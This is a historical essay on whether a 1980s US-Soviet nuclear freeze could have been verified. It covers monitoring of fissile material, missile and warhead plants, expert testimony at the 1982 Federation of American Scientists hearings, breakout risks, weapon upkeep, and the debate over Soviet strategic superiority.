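Plutonium was the easier material to control because it comes from reactors. Military production reactors are very large and give off a lot of heat, so satellites could confirm that they had shut down. Ordinary power reactors can also make weapons-grade plutonium, but their operators would have to stop and start them about every two weeks. About half of the Soviet Union's nuclear power capacity came from reactors that operators could refuel without stopping, and Fainberg thought these needed inspectors. Such a reactor would use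 about 20 times its normal amount of fuel if it were making weapons material, so even a minimal inspection would expose it. A cheater would need about as many secret reactors as there were in the whole Soviet civilian power program to make a difference within ten years.

Uranium enrichment was harder to monitor. Most enrichment plants then used gaseous diffusion, which takes enormous buildings and a lot of electricity. Centrifuge plants were about a tenth the size and used about a tenth of the energy. Fainberg tended to think that a secret centrifuge plant would not stay hidden for many years, but he wanted someone to study the question. He was more worried about laser enrichment, which he expected might mature in five to fifteen years and would be hard to detect. Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations, who chaired the questioning, asked whether the only solution was "strangling that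 technology in the cradle." Fainberg said that this was impossible and suggested monitoring uranium mines instead.

Submarines complicated matters further because their reactors ran on highly enriched uranium. The two navies could draw on existing stocks for a long time, but eventually someone would have to make more under supervision. Fainberg considered this the most serious practical arrangement left to negotiate.

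The existing stocks also limited what a production ban could achieve. The United States had about 80 tons of weapons-grade plutonium and 500 tons of highly enriched uranium, in and out of weapons. Stone asked whether the Soviet Union could increase its warheads by 10 percent just by using its material more efficiently, and von Hippel said yes. He called the ban a loose limit that would become important over a decade or so. He persuasively cited President Eisenhower's 1956 proposal for a cutoff, made when stocks were about a tenth of their 1983 size. A ban then would probably have prevented much of the later growth in multiple warheads.

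Fainberg wanted inspectors to measure the stocks as well. He thought this was feasible but would be slow and expose many people to radiation, and that an accuracy of 20 or 30 percent might be enough. But a 20 percent error in a stock of 80 tons is 16 tons, enough for 3,200 warheads at his rough figure of 5 kilograms each.

Hyland found another gap, in the time before a ban took effect. Fainberg supposed that negotiators could settle the technical questions within a year, given the political will. Hyland asked how many weapons the Soviet Union could make from that year's output. Fainberg said about 400, and von Hippel raised the estimate to 1,000. Von Hippel did not think this would make a ban less valuable, and Stone proposed an immediate moratorium during the talks. Hyland's question still points to a problem that supporters tended to leave out, which is that a government expecting a production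 ban has a reason to produce more beforehand.

For missile production, the Federation relied on testimony the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Congress in July 1981. The agency had identified 134 major final assembly plants for Soviet weapons and more than 3,500 supporting installations. It listed 49 plants making missile equipment and estimated annual missile production by type. Paine and Karas inferred that analysts who knew the plants so well would soon notice if a closed one reopened.

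This shows that the United States could have monitored the plants it knew about. Hidden plants were a separate problem, and the Congressional Research Service thought production especially hard to monitor if the missiles never went to a launch site. The model freeze also made hiding production easier than necessary, because it closed the plants that assembled complete missiles but let others keep making components. The Federation asked in its own introduction what this choice meant. A cheater could have made rocket motors and guidance sets legally and then needed only a place to assemble them. Paine's 1983 outline closed part of this gap by also banning the production of missile stages.

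### Weapons that move, and weapons with two uses

Harold Brown told Congress in 1979 that counting mobile missiles was harder than counting silos but "a manageable task." He said the Soviet Union could conceal a few launchers, but to hide a militarily significant force it would also have to hide the production, support and training that force needed. The Federation had a good example in the SS-20. The Reagan administration complained that it could not target these missiles, but it regularly published the number of launchers and was confident enough to accuse Moscow of finishing new SS-20 bases after promising to stop.

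Cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, were harder to monitor. Ground-launched ones at least needed launch vehicles, guards and peacetime bases, but a ship or attack submarine could carry nuclear cruise missiles alongside identical-looking conventional ones. The model freeze would have allowed nuclear versions only on vessels that both sides recognized as having a nuclear role. It would also have let a navy move old warheads onto cruise missiles if it gave up equal carrying capacity elsewhere, for instance by retiring a squadron of carrier aircraft from its nuclear role. To simplify verification, the two sides might have banned long-range conventional cruise missiles from all other ships. The American navy was about to put such missiles into service, so the ban would have deprived it of a useful non-nuclear weapon on those ships.

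Aircraft raised the same problem on a larger scale. A retired intelligence official told the Federation that each side had a fairly good idea of which of the other's units had a nuclear mission, because those units had special training, communications and security. The Federation concluded that it could verify a limit on their numbers with moderate to high confidence. That may have been true of peacetime deployments, but the question remained of how quickly an ordinary squadron could take on a nuclear role.

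Supporters also pointed to a SALT II rule that required visible differences between bombers and similar aircraft with other missions. According to the National Academies, critics who had supported SALT replied that even heavy bombers had caused trouble, because the Soviet Union used the same Bear and Bison aircraft for bombing, reconnaissance and naval work. They doubted that negotiators could do the same for hundreds of fighter-bombers. Hyland said freeze supporters rarely mentioned the F-15 and F-16.

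The model freeze proposed to close known warhead plants. In the United States these included Rocky Flats in Colorado, which made the fission stage of thermonuclear weapons; the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, which made parts of the second stage; and Pantex in Texas, which assembled the complete warheads. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that intelligence agencies had "no doubt" identified similar Soviet plants, but it did not name any. It expected satellites to verify the closures for two or three years, since a cheater would need at least that long to duplicate the plants secretly. During that time, the two governments would negotiate international safeguards over all nuclear facilities and stockpiles.

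Even the freeze's supporters did not claim in their plan that National Technical Means could verify a permanent ban on warheads. Steven Baker, an arms-control specialist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Observer in May 1982 that, without on-site inspections, a secret stockpile might become "a loophole big enough to drive a nuclear war through." Experts on the campaign's side replied that closing Pantex and the equivalent Soviet plants completely would make monitoring easier. But existing warheads would need repairs, so Paine's later outline kept one maintenance plant open on each side. Inspectors there would have had to distinguish a repaired warhead from an additional one.

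### Whether a total halt is easier to check

Freeze supporters argued that a complete freeze would be easier to verify than a partial one. Part of their argument, as the National Academies reported it, was that any sign of production or deployment would signal a possible violation, with no quotas to calculate. But if factories could still make battlefield weapons, the whole warhead industry would stay open, and analysts would have to work out what each shipment was for.

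To enforce the 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, seismologists had to measure the size of each Soviet explosion. Sykes explained that rock in Nevada absorbs more of one kind of seismic wave than rock at the Soviet test sites does, so analysts who applied Nevada data to Soviet tests overestimated their size. Even without that error, the uncertainty was about 50 kilotons. A reading of 151 was scientifically almost the same as one of 149, though Sykes admitted that the higher reading would ring "a political bell." Under a complete ban, seismologists would have needed to know only that an explosion had occurred, not its yield.

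Supporters also argued that a cheater would have to break several bans in turn. Paine started with a ban on new deployments. Each side could still improve its missiles under that ban, so he added a ban on testing. Factories could still build up a stock for a rapid breakout, so he added a ban on production. A government that wanted a useful new missile would then have to make, test and deploy it in secret. Fainberg calculated that if monitors had a 95 percent chance of catching illegal deployment and the same chance of catching illegal production, a cheater would have to escape detection twice, with a 5 percent chance each time. Like similar calculations about SALT II, this exaggerates the benefit if the same secrecy defeats both kinds of monitoring. It also doesn't apply to a violation that needs only one step, such as making extra copies of a warhead that engineers had already tested.

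The argument about counting depends on how complete the freeze is. Under Hyland's questioning, Paine said that he would accept replacement submarines and, if a compromise required it, one new type of bomber. He would also allow a new single-warhead missile if both sides agreed. Hyland asked why anyone should still call this a freeze. Paine answered that it would stop every current American program except the B-1 bomber and the Trident submarine. That is a fair defense of its scope, but each exception would bring back the need to separate permitted from forbidden activity, which a total halt was supposed to avoid.

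Many veterans of SALT objected that neither government would accept the inspections needed to verify a ban on making small missiles and warheads, even if such inspections could work in theory. They added that negotiating the details would be slow, and noted that the Reagan administration had not yet agreed internally on how to verify its own START proposal, which required less monitoring than a comprehensive freeze.

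This objection is compatible with the supporters' claim, because a total halt could be easier to verify than a partial one with the same inspectors present and still require more inspectors than either government would allow in. Paine mainly replied that inspection was a matter of degree. He listed ten ways to monitor compliance, from remote sensors to permanent inspectors, including reports from the public. The Federation expected to use on-site visits selectively, to explain suspicious activity that satellites had already detected. That would have kept inspections few, but it depended on satellites detecting the activity first, which nobody could rely on for warhead assembly.

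The Soviet position on inspection was unclear. The Texas Observer reported that the First Secretary of the Soviet embassy in Washington had apparently indicated that Moscow would accept on-site inspection under a comprehensive agreement. The formal Soviet proposal of October 1983 mentioned National Technical Means, the existing joint commission for complaints and, "if necessary," additional cooperative measures. Fainberg noted that the burden of inspection would be unequal, because the Soviet power reactors that most needed inspectors had no American equivalent.

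### What the two countries later allowed

The Soviet government's attitude to foreign monitors changed faster than most of these experts expected. The CIA's *Verification Issues on Strategic and Conventional Weapon Systems* (1986) reports that a House panel was still considering a comprehensive freeze bill on May 15, 1986. Later that month, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's test site. By July, American scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometers from the main Soviet site.

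The private project showed that the Soviet government would admit foreign scientists and equipment to an area it had kept closed, but it did not give the United States a working way to monitor Soviet tests. The Soviet Union had already suspended testing when the stations opened, and after it resumed in February 1987 it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its explosions. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and a 1990 protocol allowed such measurements under the 150-kiloton treaty.

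The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provided for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations, most of which are now operating. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield below 1 kiloton. These detections fit Sykes's estimates well. In 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing a strict zero-yield standard. Russia denied this. Any such explosions would have been too small for the network to identify. The treaty has never entered into force, so nobody can demand an on-site inspection under it.

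Monitoring of missile production went further than the SALT veterans had predicted. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, let each country station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, east of Moscow, where the plant had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled a permitted intercontinental missile with a similar first stage. They watched the exits day and night, measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-rayed missile canisters, eight of which they could look inside each year. Soviet inspectors did similar work at Magna, Utah. Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under the 1991 START treaty until December 2009.

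The inspectors had to tell legal missiles from illegal ones, which is harder than checking that a factory stays closed. Their work therefore supports Paine's view that a production halt at declared plants was verifiable. The United States had also demanded the right to inspect suspected sites almost anywhere, but it backed away when Moscow began to agree in 1987, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive facilities. The SALT veterans had been right that the most intrusive inspections would meet resistance, though some of the strongest resistance came from the United States.

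The INF declarations also tested American estimates of mobile missiles. The declared number of deployed SS-20 launchers was close to the published American figure. American agencies' estimates of the total number of missiles, including those in storage, had differed by hundreds, and the Soviet figure of about 650 was near the low end. Satellites had tracked the launchers and bases well but had tracked the stored missiles poorly, which supported Brown's distinction.

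Sea-launched cruise missiles never came under formal inspection. In July 1989, American scientists took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and identified a nuclear warhead inside a launch tube. The method worked at close range with the crew's cooperation, but the START treaty relied on declarations about these missiles that neither side could check. Heavy bombers were open to more inspection, and Russian inspectors could later examine American B-1s that the Air Force had converted to conventional use. Inspectors have never verified under any treaty which fighter-bombers have a nuclear role.

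Von Hippel and Fainberg thought a ban on making nuclear materials was largely verifiable, but substantive negotiations on one have not taken place, only partly because of disagreement over verification. The United Nations General Assembly called for a verifiable treaty in 1993, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva agreed to negotiate one in 1995. The United States argued in 2004 that nobody could verify such a treaty effectively, then reversed itself in 2009. Pakistan then blocked the talks, saying that the treaty would target it specifically.

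The United States and Russia stopped making plutonium for weapons anyway, and a 1997 agreement allowed each to visit the other's closed production reactors. Those visits support Fainberg's confidence about reactors. He was also right to worry about compact enrichment plants, although the problem was centrifuges rather than lasers. The Soviet Union had used centrifuges on an industrial scale since the 1960s but did not publicly acknowledge it until the late 1980s. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a finished centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, a site that satellites had photographed for decades.

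No treaty has ever verified a halt in warhead production. American estimates of the Soviet stockpile may have been far off during the freeze debate. In 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, about 12,000 more than Western analysts had generally believed. Outsiders could not confirm his figure, but if he was right, the discrepancy was many times larger than the secret additions that supporters and critics had argued about. Since the 1990s, American, Russian, British and Norwegian specialists have worked on ways to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead. Their main difficulty is that a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead can also reveal how it works, which gives each government a reason to refuse inspections of its own warheads, even if it wants to inspect another country's.

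The closest inspectors came was counting warheads on deployed missiles. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted the covered objects on its front end, using radiation detectors to check any that the host said were not nuclear. They had no right to enter warhead plants. These inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The two countries now rely on National Technical Means again to monitor each other's strategic forces. These can still count silos and submarines but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries.

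## Definitions, replacement weapons and breakout

Monitoring a freeze would have been of little use unless the two governments agreed on which acts it prohibited. Those acts were hard to define because a missile plant makes spare parts as well as missiles, and a rocket that launches satellites can also test equipment for a weapon. Experts on both sides of the freeze debate worked through this problem at a hearing that the Federation of American Scientists held in a Senate office building on September 21 and 22, 1982. Excerpts appeared that November as the federation's *Hearings* (1982).

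The four witnesses were Forsberg; Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb; Paul Warnke; and Robert Dean, deputy director of the State Department's politico-military bureau. Alton Frye chaired the panel, and most of its members did not belong to the Federation. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology from 1966 to 1976, questioned Forsberg. Garwin took questions from Frye, von Hippel, the former arms-control official Adrian Fisher, and Dimitri Simes, a Soviet-born political scientist at Johns Hopkins. Von Hippel also questioned Warnke and Dean.

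### What counts as production

Duckett began by asking Forsberg what she meant by producing a nuclear weapon. He said some people might mean the final assembly of a usable weapon, and others the manufacture of its many hundreds of components. If the freeze banned only assembly, factories could stockpile parts, ready to put together if the agreement collapsed. Banning every component would affect ordinary industry, since a warhead also contains batteries and wiring.

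Forsberg chose a position between the two. She would ban making weapons material, fabricating a warhead's nuclear parts, and joining nuclear parts to non-nuclear ones. She included the nuclear parts because they were the parts most obviously designed for weapons. Her ban did not cover the non-nuclear parts themselves, such as fuzes. The drafts also differed on missiles, since Paine's 1983 outline covered missile stages and the model freeze did not.

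Warnke, who supported the freeze, applied the Federation's presumption to such choices: new missiles should stop unless negotiators agreed otherwise. The submarine-launched Trident I was already entering service, so he would let the United States substitute it for land-based missiles under falling limits. He preferred to ban its successor, the Trident II, along with the comparable Soviet missile. Under this presumption, whoever wants an exception has to justify it, but the presumption doesn't specify what factories must stop making.

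### Counting what already exists

Duckett suspected that establishing an initial inventory might be one of the most critical problems with a production ban. As far as he knew, the United States did not clearly know how much weapons material was already on hand. If inspectors found a warhead in a depot five years into a freeze, they could not tell whether it was new without a reliable list from the start.

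Whether inspectors need an inventory depends on the type of ban. They can confirm that a plant has closed without knowing how much it made before. They need an inventory if the agreement limits totals, lets each side replace old weapons one for one, or is to be followed by reductions. Forsberg's freeze could therefore have begun without a full inventory, but her plan for the years after it would soon have required one.

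Frye asked Warnke whether the Soviet Union might supply some of the missing information by declaring its main production plants, since Soviet negotiators had, after long discussion, provided figures on their own forces for SALT II. Warnke was "quite hopeful." In his experience, once the Soviets had made such a decision, they were prepared to follow its logic.

He turned out to be right about missiles. The Soviet declarations under the 1987 INF Treaty listed missiles, bases and production plants. But neither country has ever given inspectors a complete inventory of its warheads. Duckett's doubts about nuclear material applied even to a government's knowledge of its own stocks. When the U.S. Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records showed about 2.8 tons more than it could find by measurement. At Fainberg's rough figure of 5 kilograms per weapon, that would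 be enough for about 560 warheads, though most of the gap probably came from measurement errors and material stuck in pipes or lost as waste.

### Breakout through the space program

Duckett's next example was missile guidance. A long-range missile measures its acceleration in flight, and a computer uses the measurements to work out the missile's position. Rockets that put satellites into orbit use similar equipment. Duckett said he would be "very hard-pressed" to see how a treaty could limit the quality of missile guidance without severely restricting space activity.

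Forsberg replied that a government would have to adapt, test, produce and install a civilian advance before it became a weapon, and she doubted that a government could do all this on a large scale without being caught. To check the hardware, she suggested that crews service their missiles only at times announced in advance, possibly with a foreign observer present, or that inspectors visit at random. Some secret upgrading could still go undetected, but she thought it would be too minor to threaten the freeze. She also expected the freeze to last only five or ten years while the two sides negotiated reductions, which would remove many of the aging weapons that might otherwise need replacing.

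Duckett agreed that the time limit was critical, and said nobody could sensibly discuss a strategic arms agreement of indefinite length. But even an agreement lasting five to ten years left the problem of breakout, a rapid move beyond its limits using capabilities prepared while it was in force. In his example, engineers test a new guidance system extensively on space rockets but never put it on a missile, so they break no rule. If their government then leaves the agreement, it might be able to produce the system for its missiles within months. Duckett did not think this was a reason to stop considering a freeze, but he admitted that he did not know how to deal with it "in terms of surefire verification."

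Forsberg answered that she knew of no coming advance that would significantly alter the military balance. If she was right, breakout would be less dangerous even if nobody could prevent it. But her answer was a forecast about technology, and Duckett was asking what would happen if such a forecast proved wrong.

Garwin gave the example of a Titan rocket that the United States had used to put several communications satellites into orbit at once. He thought the device that released them could have served as a "bus," the part of a missile that aims several warheads at different targets. If a treaty banned the firing of military rockets, he expected military and civilian rockets to become more alike, so that engineers could get their tests through the space program. By this reasoning, Forsberg's complete ban on missile tests would have made Duckett's problem worse.

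When Frye came back to missile testing during Warnke's testimony, Duckett was more reassuring. He said the Soviet military tended to test a weapon fully before deploying it, and he was very confident that the United States would detect a significant change to a missile fairly early in a five-year freeze. He had argued against American schemes to replace full tests with tests in space, because a warhead also has to survive its fall through the atmosphere. He was less comfortable about a freeze lasting "many, many years," since engineers would have time to find ways around the rules.

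Freeze supporters also relied on the production ban, which was meant to keep either side from stockpiling finished weapons. According to the National Academies' account, they argued that even a stockpile built only as insurance would look to the other side like preparation to leave the freeze. A cheater in Duckett's example would therefore have had better designs but no missiles or warheads in storage, and would have needed working factories before it gained much. The time needed would have depended on whether the agreement left the factories intact, as the model freeze did by putting warhead plants into "caretaker status."

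A questioner raised the related worry that, under a test ban, American weapons scientists might leave to design better television sets while their Soviet counterparts stayed in the laboratory, ready to resume testing. Garwin, who had worked part-time at an American weapons laboratory for many years, thought the United States could keep its scientists just as well, because they could study astrophysics or fusion in the meantime. If the Soviets tested something new, the Americans would get to work, and both sides would still have their existing weapons.

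An earlier moratorium gives both men some support. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed on September 1, 1961, two days after announcing that it would, and set off more than 50 explosions in about two months, including the largest in history. It had obviously prepared during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962. The Soviet head start of several months embarrassed Washington but did not overcome the large American lead in deliverable weapons.

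### Whether a freeze should have an end date

Garwin saw a danger in the time limit that Duckett and Forsberg both favored. He said each side might manufacture weapons during a fixed-term freeze that covered only deployment, and would develop new designs if the freeze covered manufacturing too. As the end approached, both sides would face "almost irresistible pressure to break out," and neither government would want to renew the freeze or cut the forces it had ready.

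The argument depends on what each government expects to happen when the freeze is due to expire. If both expect renewal, preparing for an arms race mostly wastes money, but if either expects the other to race, it has a reason to prepare, and its preparations give the other side the same reason. An expiration date in the treaty strengthens the expectation of a race because officials have to plan for that date. Garwin said he would not worry about improvements in Soviet air defenses over a modest period such as five years, so he did not mean that a short freeze would itself expose American forces.

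In the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter of April 1983, Paine tried to avoid the problem by outlining a freeze with no end date. A conference every five years would consider revisions or withdrawal. This put the burden on the side that wanted to leave, but it also created the open-ended agreement that Duckett thought nobody could sensibly discuss. By contrast, the National Academies reported that, according to opponents, the resolution the House passed the following month required the freeze to end if the two sides did not achieve reductions within a specified period. A government could then have escaped the freeze simply by blocking the reductions.

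The record of fixed-term agreements is mixed. SALT I's five-year interim limits on missile launchers expired in October 1977 with no replacement in force. Both governments said they would continue to observe them, and neither rushed to build launchers. But both had put more warheads on their permitted launchers during those five years, so they had less need to break out. Garwin's pattern is easier to see at the end of the START treaty. Russia began flight-testing the RS-24, a missile with multiple warheads, in 2007 and brought it into service only after START expired in December 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, then counted the missile under its limits.

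### The studies nobody had done

Simes pressed Garwin on whether a comprehensive freeze would be unfeasible even if both governments suddenly showed good will. Garwin agreed that it would be, "because we have not done the studies already." He thought the United States could complete them in about two years through an expanded arms control agency, but he preferred that independent American and Soviet organizations do them together and compare their methods.

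Von Hippel then asked whether the two governments could adopt a smaller package as an initial freeze and spend the two years studying what to add. The package would include SALT II, which already existed; a test ban, on which talks had made progress; and a ban on making weapons material, which was less advanced but fairly well defined. Garwin, a critic of the comprehensive freeze, said this was technically feasible. He thought governments with the political will could complete, sign and ratify such agreements in a couple of months. He also told Frye that any reasonable freeze would reduce the pressure on both countries to launch their missiles while under attack.

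His timetable was too optimistic, though, because only SALT II had a complete text. Warnke testified the next day that the Carter administration had never agreed internally to propose a ban on making weapons material, and Fisher said the United States had last proposed one in the first months of the Nixon administration. Alan Neidle, who had helped negotiate the test ban, told the Federation in 1983 that the parties could have finished it in a year if both had really been ready to compromise.

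The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control* describes a 1983 conference at which freeze proponents, arms-control specialists and officials tried to identify the essential issues and draw up an agenda. The conference grew out of the widening split between the freeze movement and the specialists.

Duckett told the Federation's panel at the end that he had arrived with a negative view of the freeze, based on very little knowledge, and had thought it too simplistic. After two days, he believed that the word "freeze" covered several ideas of "great merit" that deserved further consideration. He did not endorse Forsberg's version or withdraw his questions about inventories and breakout.

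### Replacing a missile without improving it

Weapons wear out, so even a complete freeze needed rules for upkeep. Freeze supporters told the National Academies that aircraft and missiles could be kept going almost indefinitely by replacing parts. The Air Force had received its last B-52 bombers between 1960 and 1962 and expected them to serve into the 1990s or beyond. Mechanics could take parts from retired planes, and a factory could reopen a production line for parts that ran out. Technicians could replace worn guidance components and computers in missiles. Supporters thought that maintaining weapons this way would be no real problem for five to ten years and would be manageable for 20 to 30.

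Forsberg's permission to replace a worn-out missile with another of the same type sits awkwardly with her ban on producing missiles. The replacement would have to come from spares made before the freeze, which would eventually run out, or from a production line that stayed open under supervision. A plant that can build ten replacements a year can usually build more, so inspectors would have had to count them. The main drafts of a freeze dealt with upkeep differently:

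| | Forsberg, 1982 | Paine, 1983 | Soviet proposal, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-out missiles | New parts, or a new missile of the same type | New production only by an exception agreed at a five-year review | Replacement within "the normal requirements of operation" |
| Missile flight tests | None | No new types; perhaps a few reliability tests a year | Only types already deployed |
| Duration | Five to ten years | Indefinite | A first step toward reductions |

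The Soviet wording was the loosest, since each military would have had its own idea of what its operations normally required. Paine's was the strictest, because permission to produce would have expired when the next review began. He told Frye that replacements could be less capable than the originals but not better.

Dean's testimony showed why supporters insisted on this. He said the Minuteman missiles would eventually have to be replaced, partly because of their age, and that "the replacement is the MX." The MX carried ten warheads, compared with three on the newest Minuteman, and was more accurate. Von Hippel made a similar point about the Trident II, arguing that its main improvement over the Trident I was the ability to destroy silos. Dean mentioned its longer range and said its designers had cared far more about survivability. Von Hippel understood that the Navy did not plan to use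 the extra range and wanted more and larger warheads instead.

A rule limiting replacement to the same type would have excluded the MX and the Trident II, but such a rule is harder to apply to parts. A factory asked in 1990 for a guidance computer designed in the 1960s might find a better one easier to make than an exact copy. Critics complained, with some justice, that even the freeze's proponents had not clearly defined permissible repair for every kind of weapon. The START negotiators later settled part of the question by listing changes that made a missile a new type, such as a difference of 10 percent or more in length or launch weight. This list works for large changes, which inspectors can measure, but does little to limit improvements to a missile's internal parts.

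Experience since then favors the freeze's supporters on durability. The B-52s are still flying, and the Minuteman III, first deployed in 1970, is still in its silos with rebuilt motors and new guidance electronics. But work on the W76, a warhead carried by Trident missiles, shows that repair and improvement can be hard to separate. Between 2008 and 2018, the United States fitted the W76 with a new fuze as part of a program to extend the warhead's life. The fuze can adjust the height of the explosion to make up for an error in aim. The analysts Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol argued in 2017 that such fuzes had roughly tripled the American missile force's ability to destroy hardened targets. A fuze is a non-nuclear part, so Forsberg's list at the hearing would not have stopped a factory from making it.

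### Tritium and declining reliability

Tritium, which Forsberg exempted from her ban on making nuclear materials, boosts the fission explosion that sets off a thermonuclear warhead. If too much of the tritium has decayed, the main stage may not ignite. A stockpile loses about 5.6 percent a year, so about three-quarters would remain after five years and 56 percent after ten.

The two sides could have managed without new tritium if they had reduced their arsenals fast enough. Paine proposed cutting the SALT II limits by 7.5 percent a year. If warheads had fallen at the same rate, each side could have taken more tritium from retired warheads than it lost to decay in the rest. The United States later did something similar, refilling its remaining warheads largely with tritium from retired ones. It stopped regular tritium production in 1988 and did not resume until 2003, by which time its stockpile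 had fallen from about 23,000 warheads to about 10,000. A freeze without reductions would have needed the supervised reactors that Forsberg allowed.

Missiles were a harder choice because Forsberg wanted their reliability to become less certain. Paine's outline explained why by distinguishing deterrent confidence from first-strike confidence. A country can deter an attack even if many of its missiles fail, but a first strike has to destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles on schedule.

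Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker aims two warheads, from different missiles, at each of 1,000 silos. If 90 percent of its missiles work and a warhead that arrives has an 85 percent chance of destroying the silo, about 55 silos survive. This is consistent with Dean's testimony at the hearing that a Soviet strike could eliminate between 90 and 98 percent of American land-based missiles. If only 70 percent of the missiles work, about 164 silos survive, three times as many. The same drop in reliability would reduce the warheads delivered by a country retaliating with 2,000 from 1,800 to 1,400, which would still be catastrophic for the other side.

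The attacker could partly compensate by aiming three warheads at each silo, which would bring the number of survivors back down to about 66. But this would take 50 percent more warheads, and the first explosions might destroy those arriving later. A larger problem is that the attacker's planners would not know whether the true reliability was 90 percent or 50 percent, or whether one undiscovered fault affected every missile of the same type.

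Garwin accepted that nuclear warheads did not need explosive tests to prove they worked, but he disagreed with Forsberg about missiles, which are full of small seals and other parts that can fail. He did not think the United States could rely on its submarine missiles, the main deterrent, without firing one occasionally, though a few such firings would be enough. Engineers could also learn from space launches and from running the engines of a missile clamped to the ground. If he was right about these substitutes, a ban on missile tests would have reduced confidence in the missiles more slowly than Forsberg hoped, and the country with the busier space program would have kept more of that confidence.

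The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and the directors of its weapons laboratories have continued to certify the stockpile, which supports Garwin's argument about warheads. Neither country has ever stopped flight-testing its missiles, so no one knows how quickly its generals would lose confidence in them without tests.

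## Whether a freeze would have fixed a Soviet strategic advantage

Even a freeze that both governments could define and verify would have preserved the forces they had when it began. Burt and other officials objected that this would keep the United States behind. Critics such as Nye objected that it would preserve dangerous weapons and block safer replacements, regardless of which side was ahead. People often treated the two arguments as one because both concerned the same American missile silos, but evidence that the two sides were at parity counters only Burt's argument.

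### Who was ahead

On March 31, 1982, Reagan rejected an immediate freeze because, he said, the Soviet Union had a "definite margin of superiority." According to the National Academies, supporters of START said that Moscow led in every simple count of forces except total warheads.

Most of the figures below come from the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Reagan appointed and the retired general Brent Scowcroft chaired. The 1982 figures come from *The freeze and the counterforce race*, by Feiveson and von Hippel.

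| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers, 1983 | 1,047 | nearly 1,400 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles, 1983 | about 2,150 | over 5,000 |
| Payload of land-based missiles, 1983 (United States = 1) | 1 | about 4 |
| Submarine missiles, 1983 | 568 | 950 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles, 1983 | about 5,000 | almost 2,000 |
| Bombers, 1983 | about 330 | about 150 |
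| Bomber weapons, 1982 | 2,570 | 313 |
| All strategic warheads, 1982 | 9,378 | 8,029 |

In these figures, the Soviet Union again led in launchers and payload, while the United States led in warheads. The Soviet lead in payload came largely from heavy missiles like the SS-18, and the Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (1982) objected that a freeze would solidify Soviet supremacy in them. But comparisons of missile payload left out bombers, and American bombers could carry much more than Soviet ones.

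The bomber totals depended on which aircraft were included. In its longer critique of November 1982, the Heritage Foundation counted 376 American and 835 Soviet bombers, including medium-range aircraft. The Scowcroft Commission left out the Soviet Backfire but included about 60 medium-range FB-111s in its American total.

Heritage also compared equivalent megatonnage, a measure of how much city area an arsenal could destroy. The formula raises each warhead's yield in megatons to the power of two-thirds, because the area destroyed by a blast grows more slowly than its energy, and adds the results. Heritage gave the Soviet Union 8,440 and the United States 2,107, a Soviet lead of four to one. The same formula applied to Feiveson and von Hippel's inventory gives about 2,130 for American missiles alone and nearly 4,000 with the bombers, so Heritage seems to have left the bombers out. The Soviet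 total from that inventory is about 6,250, which reduces the Soviet lead to about 1.6 to 1.

"Rough parity" was a fair description of these arsenals, though it required a judgment about which differences canceled out. Critics had a stronger argument about timing. Heritage counted 19 new or improved Soviet strategic missiles since 1971, compared with three American ones. Heritage padded its list by counting four versions of the SS-18 separately, but the President's Commission on Strategic Forces also found that the Soviet Union had deployed more than half of its land-based missiles since the last American one went into service. A freeze in 1983 would have come after a round of Soviet modernization and just before an American one.

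### The feared first strike

Strategists worried about how the Soviet Union might use its lead in land-based missiles in a war. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a common assumption of the late 1970s that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. At ten warheads per missile, those 210 would carry two warheads for every American silo.

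According to this argument, the president would be left after the attack with submarine missiles that were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos and bombers that took hours to arrive. He could retaliate against Soviet cities, but the Soviet Union would still have most of its missiles and could destroy American cities in return. He might therefore do nothing. If Soviet leaders expected that, they could get their way in a crisis without firing.

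Strategists called the dangerous period the "window of vulnerability," which was supposed to open in the early 1980s and close when new American missiles arrived later in the decade. Henry Kissinger was the best-known convert to this view. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), he dismissed strategic superiority as meaningless in 1974, just after negotiating with Moscow, but by 1979 he thought American superiority had been valuable and the approaching Soviet superiority was cause for concern. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (September 1981) reported his warning of five to seven dangerous years and objected that no Soviet authority had endorsed the idea of such a window. The lack of an endorsement was weak evidence, since a government planning to exploit the window would hardly have said so.

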